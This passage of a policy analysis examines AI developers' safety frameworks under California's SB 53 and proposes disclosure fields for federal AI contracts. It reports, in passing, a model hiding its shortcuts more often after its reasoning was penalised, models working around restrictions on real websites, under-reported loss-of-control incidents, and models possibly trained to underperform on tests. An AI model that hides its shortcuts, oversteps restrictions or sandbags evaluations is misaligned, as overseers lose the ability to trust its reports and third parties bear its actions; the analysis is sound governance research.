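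Meta's changelog gives a full account. It records that the consequence of reaching the "high" risk threshold changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The entry is not boilerplate, even though the change it describes weakened Meta's commitment.

Developers were no more forthcoming in revisions completed after SB 53 took effect. They did not fully identify 67% of the changes, compared with 60% before, though there are too few revisions for this difference to mean much. Zhu found no published explanation for xAI's June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes. If SB 53 covers that document and xAI published no justification elsewhere, the company may have broken the requirement to justify material changes within 30 days. No regulator appears to have alleged this.

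### Anthropic gives up its unilateral promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did, and to pausing if it couldn't. But an exception let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was already creating the same risk. Version 3.0, in force since February 24, 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment.

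The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some commitments apply only if Anthropic is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

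Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap that sets public goals. It says it will openly grade its own progress toward these goals, but that they are not "hard commitments."

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Expert reviewers for its AI Safety Index said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the institute's report as suggesting that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

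GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research center, was more sympathetic. It raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but argued that, on balance, it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it wouldn't follow.

The revision made the policy weaker, but not more generic. The current version gives two tests for when Anthropic would consider AI research automated. One is whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is whether AI progress has reached twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, plausibly because of automation. The new text probably makes it easier to predict what Anthropic will do, though it leaves anyone who was counting on the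 old promise for protection worse off.

Anthropic explained the main change at length but was less thorough about the rest. Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0, and the announcement gave no indication of 27 of them. One of those 27 removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five other revisions of the policy, but not for this one, which is the largest.

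### Separate documents for the law

To comply with SB 53, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It introduced the framework in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (December 19, 2025), where it said the older policy would remain voluntary and praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their commitments later. Two months later, Anthropic openly abandoned its best-known commitment. Because that commitment was in the voluntary policy, the change didn't have to meet SB 53's requirements for revising a framework.

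OpenAI (2026) did something similar on May 28, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework but kept its older Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach. OpenAI says the new document is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code.

This split matters because SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its "frontier AI framework". If that term covers only the document the company designates, the company can put its more ambitious promises in a different document and break them without risking a fine under SB 53. A court might still treat a broken voluntary promise as a misleading statement, but that would be harder to prove.

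The difference is clearest in OpenAI's rules for models that are dangerously good at hacking. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a "high" cybersecurity risk rating can trigger specific safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes three tiers of hacking ability in some detail. The second, for example, includes models that can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". But the document promises "appropriate safety mitigations" for all three tiers without assigning specific safeguards to any of them.

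OpenAI's framework doesn't name a test for hacking ability or give a score, although OpenAI says it sets performance levels in advance. OpenAI also says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it doesn't define an acceptable level, so an outsider couldn't show that it had broken the rule.

Both documents make loose commitments on outside testing. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will work with third parties to test its safeguards if it considers this necessary and good testing is available. In the legal document, OpenAI says it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the legal document, which might help explain the wording.

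Anthropic's two documents seem closer to each other, at least on the threshold for automated AI research. Zhu reprints the compliance framework's changelog, which shows that Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026 to match the voluntary policy. Neither company says in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic writes in the voluntary policy that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about them.

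The voluntary policy is fairly concrete about consequences. If AI research becomes automated, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work, use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior, and publish the results after review by at least one outside expert. The compliance framework also covers mitigations, but Stelling and colleagues judged the voluntary policy of the time more comprehensive. Zhu reports that Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions of the compliance framework from its website. The changelog shows that Anthropic revised its risk tiers in March 2026, but readers can't check whether it made them stricter or looser.

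### An alleged breach

No court or regulator appears to have found a breach of a framework under SB 53. The best-known allegation came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said the release lacked the safeguards against misaligned behavior that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required at that level.

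OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and experts indicated this one couldn't. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. It also called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

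The framework did not let outsiders predict what OpenAI would do when a model reached a threshold. At least two groups of close readers expected safeguards that OpenAI didn't think it had to apply. They may have misread the document, or OpenAI may have broken its promise, but in either case the text did not make clear which safeguards were required.

The ambiguity also helped OpenAI defend itself. Three months later it published its separate legal framework, in which reaching a cybersecurity tier triggers no particular safeguard. OpenAI said it wrote the document to comply with the new laws, and there is no evidence that the dispute influenced it. But a similar complaint about a future model would now be harder to bring under SB 53.

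The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have done only limited assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks, partly because little information is public and no standardized external audit exists. The lack of proven breaches is therefore weak evidence of how well developers follow their frameworks.

### Reports of what went wrong

Developers do publish specific and embarrassing facts, but usually in reports about a model or an event. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it accidentally penalized a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. The model then discussed shortcuts less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Other developers can learn from that figure, which is specific to Google's training run.

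In the same month, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The report is more specific than a framework that only promises to "monitor model behavior and respond appropriately", because it describes what the monitoring found and what Anthropic did about it.

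But developers have a lot of control over which events the public hears about, so these two reports can't show how often such events happen. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company told the public about far fewer loss-of-control incidents than it reported to investigators.

### Copying or common practice?

The frameworks clearly share some wording. OpenAI's legal framework defines the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in almost exactly the same words as METR's example, including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". METR drew mainly on the EU Code and released its text for anyone to reuse, so the Code is probably the common source. The passage would count as boilerplate if judged only by shared wording, but two companies defining a risk the same way does little harm and makes their frameworks easier to compare.

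Industry practice also shapes the law. CSIS found that the state frontier AI bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did. Frameworks may therefore resemble each other because companies copied the law, because lawmakers copied companies, or because companies all face the same risks. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both set a threshold for models that help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons, possibly because that is the right place to set one.

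No study seems to have measured how much wording the frameworks share, as Dyer and colleagues did for the 10-K. Such a study would have only about a dozen documents to compare, and fewer written for SB 53. OpenAI has had its legal framework for six months, and Anthropic's website no longer has three of the four versions of its own. Researchers can already show that the limits are vague and that most revisions have weakened commitments, but they can't yet tell whether SB 53 is making the documents better or worse.

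## How could a federal contract keep a required safety framework informative?

A federal agency that buys AI can ask for more disclosure than California's SB 53 requires and refuse to sign a contract until the developer supplies it. The agency can do this before researchers know whether SB 53 is working.

The government already sets terms for AI suppliers, though not for their safety frameworks. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, issued a clause on large language models that took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that weakens a model's guardrails. The government may also run its own automated tests, including safety tests, and stop using the model at any time.

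GSA's AI contract clause mainly protects government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), and doesn't appear to require a safety framework. But GSA still has to put the clause through formal rulemaking, with a public comment period, and could add such a requirement then.

### Rewriting a generic sentence

Suppose a developer gives this account of its testing: "We test our models for dangerous capabilities and apply appropriate safeguards." Any competitor could write the same sentence, and hardly any later event could contradict it. A more informative version might read as follows (the names, date and figures are invented):

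> Our threshold is the ability to break into a defended corporate network without human help. We treat a model as having crossed it if it completes at least 40% of the attacks in the Redwall test. We then restrict the model to vetted customers until our chief safety officer, Dana Ruiz, approves wider access. Model K completed 46% on March 3, 2027.

An outsider can now predict what the developer will do with Model K and check whether it did. If the model is on general sale a week later and Ruiz hasn't approved it, the developer has broken its framework. Readers can also argue that 40% is too high, which they couldn't do if the framework only said "appropriate".

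The generic sentence scores 0 on the specificity formula (specific terms divided by total words). The rewrite has four specific terms (40%, Dana Ruiz, 46% and the date) in 60 words, so it scores 4/60, or about 0.07. The name of the test is one of the most useful facts in the passage, but it doesn't count because it isn't a person, place or organization.

It is easy to beat that score without telling the reader anything about safety. Here is another invented example:

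> In March 2027, our teams in San Francisco, London and Tokyo met experts from NIST and Stanford and reaffirmed our 100% commitment to safety.

This sentence has seven specific terms in 24 words and scores 0.29, more than four times the score of the useful version. An agency that graded frameworks by specificity would reward padding, so it would do better to check for particular facts.

Even the useful version omits some facts readers need to interpret the 46%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. One is to report which safeguards were active during the test. Model K might have scored 46% without safeguards and 5% with safeguards that made it refuse most requests about hacking. Another is to report whether the developer chose its trigger score before or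 after running the test.

In their sample text, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is also treated as strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills, while a higher score is only weak evidence that it has them and leads to more testing. A developer that isn't sure what its test proves could still commit to a trigger score like this, because the score doesn't have to settle whether the model is dangerous.

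### Six required fields

A contract could require six fields, each with a fixed place in the document. No study has tested any of them in an AI safety framework, so the support comes mostly from other kinds of disclosure. In the table, "evidence" means researchers have measured what similar disclosures revealed or changed. "Analogy" means another regime has a similar rule or problem, but nobody has measured whether this remedy works. "Reasoning" means there is no close precedent.

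| Field | What the developer enters | Regime that suggests it | Failure it prevents | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | Each dangerous ability, and the score that counts as reaching it | SEC environmental rule, under which companies choose a dollar threshold up to a cap | Undefined limits such as "severe" risk | Analogy |
| Tests and results | Test, date, model version, conditions, score and who ran it | US mine-safety records and market-risk figures | "Below our threshold", with no sign of how close the model came | Evidence |
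| Safeguards | What follows at each threshold, any extra conditions, and who decides | Australian modern slavery statements, whose commitments outsiders later checked | Promises of "appropriate" measures | Analogy |
| Internal use | Models past a threshold that staff already use, and the safeguards on them | Market-risk figures, which were less useful because companies could exclude some positions | Silence about the most capable models | Analogy |
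| Departures | Each failure to follow the framework, with the date, reason and approver, or "none" | Canada's questionnaire, in which many organizations admitted not assessing their policies | Breaches that come out only through leaks or lawsuits | Mostly reasoning |
| Changes | Old and new wording of each changed commitment, with the reason | SEC risk factors, whose edits helped predict share returns | Weakened promises that nobody announces | Evidence |

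The case for requiring numbers is the strongest. Hope and colleagues concluded from share-price results that regulators could make risk disclosures more informative by asking for more quantitative ones. AI developers have seldom volunteered both a test and the score that would trigger a response. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), xAI was the only frontier company whose framework named its tests in July 2025, and it hadn't yet decided on those scores.

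The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why the safeguards field needs room for conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* said the company was treating the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity and activating the associated safeguards, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that on page 29 OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. If the framework had been required to list extra conditions and how to test for them, OpenAI would have had to disclose its condition about long independent work, and the lack of a robust test for it, before it had a model to release.

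The same field should give the job title of the person who decides, so that the agency knows whom to call. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic gave final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI gave them to its "Leadership", which doesn't identify a particular person to contact.

Internal use matters because a model can be dangerous before it is released. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Nathan Calvin of Encode and Midas Project founder Tyler Johnson both thought a model OpenAI was using internally had reached "critical", the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework. Calvin said the framework requires safeguards at that level before development can continue, and he asked whether OpenAI disputed the rating. An internal-use field would have required OpenAI to answer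 that question routinely.

The evidence for the changes field shows that edits are informative, but it doesn't show that companies would list every edit if a contract required it. This is the easiest field to check, though, because the agency has both versions and can compare them with software in a few minutes.

### Policy, results and incidents

The invented passage about Redwall mixes policy and results, which belong in separate documents. The threshold, the trigger score, the safeguard and Ruiz's role are policy, and should stay the same until the developer has a reason to change them. Model K's score is a result, and the next model will have a different one. If the developer published both policy and results only in a yearly framework, the results would soon be out of date, but publishing both only with each model would let it choose the trigger after seeing the score.

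The framework should therefore contain the thresholds, the planned tests, the safeguards and the list of changes. The developer should publish the test results in a separate report for each model it releases, and write one for any internal model that crosses a threshold. It should also report departures from the framework and other incidents separately, because they can't wait for a release or an annual review.

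Incident reports could have the same deadline as GSA's clause, which, Wiley notes, requires a contractor to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. The 72 hours could start when the developer discovers a departure from its framework, rather than when it decides that the incident is material, as under the SEC's cybersecurity rule.

The contract must also specify which document counts as the framework, since OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a voluntary policy alongside the one it wrote to comply with the law. The contract could let a developer leave promises out of the binding document if it lists them. This idea is based on reasoning alone. The list wouldn't make the voluntary promises enforceable, but a buyer would know which ones it couldn't rely on.

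### When to refuse a submission

The agency should treat a submission as incomplete if it lacks any of these:

- a score or other observable condition that shows when a model has crossed each threshold
- a named test for each threshold, or an admission that no adequate test exists and an account of what the developer will do in the meantime
- at least one particular safeguard for each threshold
- the post of the person who can approve or stop a release
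- an answer on internal use and on departures, even if the answer is "none"
- a marked copy showing every change since the last version

The same rule should apply to model reports that leave out the score, the date or the test conditions. Writing only "appropriate safeguards" should count as leaving the answer blank.

An agency should not treat a submission as incomplete because it reports a high score or a departure from the framework. If it turned developers away for such reports, it would soon receive fewer of them. It may still decide that a model is too dangerous to buy, but that is a separate question from whether the document is complete. The agency also should not require certainty about a threshold that a developer can't yet measure well. A reasonable entry in that case would be a decision like OpenAI's to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk without definitive evidence.

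Developers should have a chance to fix omissions. The agency could send a list of missing fields and allow, say, 30 days to supply them. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a similar step in the June draft of GSA's clause, which required written notice and a chance to correct the problem before the government could terminate a contract for cause. There is reasonable evidence for this approach, because companies usually change their filings when SEC staff ask them to. The agency should also publish its requests, since companies seem to learn from the SEC letters their competitors receive.

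### Secrets and the confidential annex

Developers will object to precise disclosures because some details would help attackers or rivals, such as the prompts that got past a safeguard or the techniques that bring out a model's full abilities in a test. The contract could allow a confidential annex for those details. Other details could be public, since an attacker gains nothing from learning who approves a release, and a competitor gains very little from a test score.

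A confidential annex is better than an exemption because someone outside the company still reads the details. The June draft of GSA's clause exempted trade secrets from some documentation duties, so a developer could keep them from the government as well as the public. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers withhold hazardous details from a public report if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body.

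Developers often need to redact less than they might think. The same researchers give an invented biology question with the pathogen and the laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still see what kind of task the model faced, roughly how many words are missing from the answer, and how hard the question is compared with the rest of the test.

When facts move into an annex, outsiders can't compare developers on them or tell whether the agency was too lenient. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, raises a similar problem. It sets up classified tests of models' hacking abilities and asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard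 and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers' money, also assess the models.

Secrecy also removes the kind of outside pressure that seems to have made American mines safer. The public version should therefore list each item the developer withheld, the reason, and who has read it.

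### Tests that expire and tests that developers can game

A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones today may be useless in six months, when every new model passes it. This is a good reason not to name tests in the contract. The developer could choose its tests and replace them when necessary, as long as it runs the old and new tests on the same model and publishes both scores. If a model completes 90% of Redwall and 35% of its successor, readers can see roughly how the two tests compare. The threshold wouldn't need to change, because breaking into a defended network means the same thing whichever test the developer uses.

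Developers may also game the fields. They could pick a trigger that is easy to defend, such as 95%, or train a model to do badly on Redwall without making it less able to attack real networks. McCaslin and colleagues tried to discourage superficial compliance by asking narrow questions. They would ask what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answers, rather than "how did you develop the test?" That makes padding harder, but they grade only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a clear description of a bad test.

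Tests that the agency runs itself and the developer hasn't seen are a better protection, and GSA's clause already allows them. If Model K fails Redwall but does well on the government's hacking tests, the agency has reason to ask why. Few disclosure regimes other than mine safety allow such a direct check.

### Ambition and cost

Making promises binding probably leads developers to promise less. Required fields would stop a developer from using vague language, but not from making weaker commitments. Stelling and colleagues also mention an argument that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. For example, a developer that must restrict any model scoring 40% or more has a strong incentive to test a new model in ways that keep its score below 40%.

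Keeping safety commitments voluntary doesn't stop companies from weakening them either. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, before SB 53 became law, it dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places.

As a compromise, the contract could penalize false or missing entries heavily and openly reported departures lightly. A developer could then set a strict threshold and, if the threshold proved unworkable, explain the departure. But a promise protects people less when breaking it carries only a light penalty. An agency that wants candid frameworks may have to accept some weak ones, though it can still decline to buy from a developer whose safeguards are too weak.

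Small vendors shouldn't have to write frameworks for models they didn't build. Suppose a company with 20 employees sells an agency a chatbot that uses a large developer's model to answer questions about benefits. The company could identify the model, link to the developer's framework and report any safeguards it changed. Only the developer would complete the six fields.

The extra work should be modest for developers who already test their models properly. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template and found that many of their criteria take only a few sentences to satisfy. A federal rule could also save some effort, because California can accept incident reports made under federal rules with similar standards (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*).

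Deciding which developers to cover is harder. A threshold based on revenue or computing power spares small companies but can miss risky models. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that DeepSeek's models at the time would have fallen below SB 53's computing threshold, even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests using the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification, which has three levels of requirements and compulsory checks, as a guide for AI purchases. An agency could similarly base its requirements on what a model can do and where the agency will use it.

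### How a government buyer differs from an investor

The evidence on risk factors comes from securities filings, which thousands of investors may read but none can reject. A contracting agency can reject a framework, ask what a sentence means, test the model and stop using it. Contracts look more promising than securities law in this respect, because vague text seems to persist where no reader can demand changes.

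But the agency may need the product too much to refuse it. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that in May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight frontier AI companies for its classified networks, including SpaceX, OpenAI and Google. If only two or three of them can do a particular job, a threat to reject one over a blank field isn't very credible. The UK government kept buying from suppliers whose modern slavery statements fell short of its own guidance, even though those suppliers were presumably much easier to replace than the AI companies.

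The US government has shown that it will drop an important AI supplier, but not for having a weak safety framework. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* says federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute with the Defense Department, which reportedly wanted to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". The government was objecting to restrictions on the model.

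The first draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have barred contractors from refusing to produce an output because of their own discretionary policies (Holland & Knight, 2026). The final clause still takes precedence over any contractor policy that conflicts with it, according to Wiley. A safety framework is arguably such a policy, so a contract that requires one should also specify that the clause doesn't override it. Otherwise an agency could demand a detailed list of safeguards and then tell the developer to ignore those safeguards.

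A buyer also cares mainly about its own use of the model, while a framework is supposed to protect everyone. An agency that only wants help summarizing documents has little reason to ask how a developer controls its unreleased models. And a contract can't bind developers that don't sell to the government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends including audits in government purchasing, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defense, but warns for this reason that purchasing rules are unlikely to fully address the risks.

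The small number of developers makes it harder to measure whether the requirement works. Researchers also can't test each document by its effect on share price, because some developers aren't publicly traded and others are small parts of huge companies. But an agency can read a dozen frameworks in full, while SEC staff have to choose which filings to review.

The agency could instead test whether outside readers can use a framework to predict what the developer will do. Before each major release, it would give several readers the framework and the model's test results, and ask them which safeguards the developer will apply and who will approve the release. If the readers disagree, the text is probably too vague. If they agree but the developer does something else, either the developer has departed from its framework or the framework left out something important, and the agency should ask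 which.
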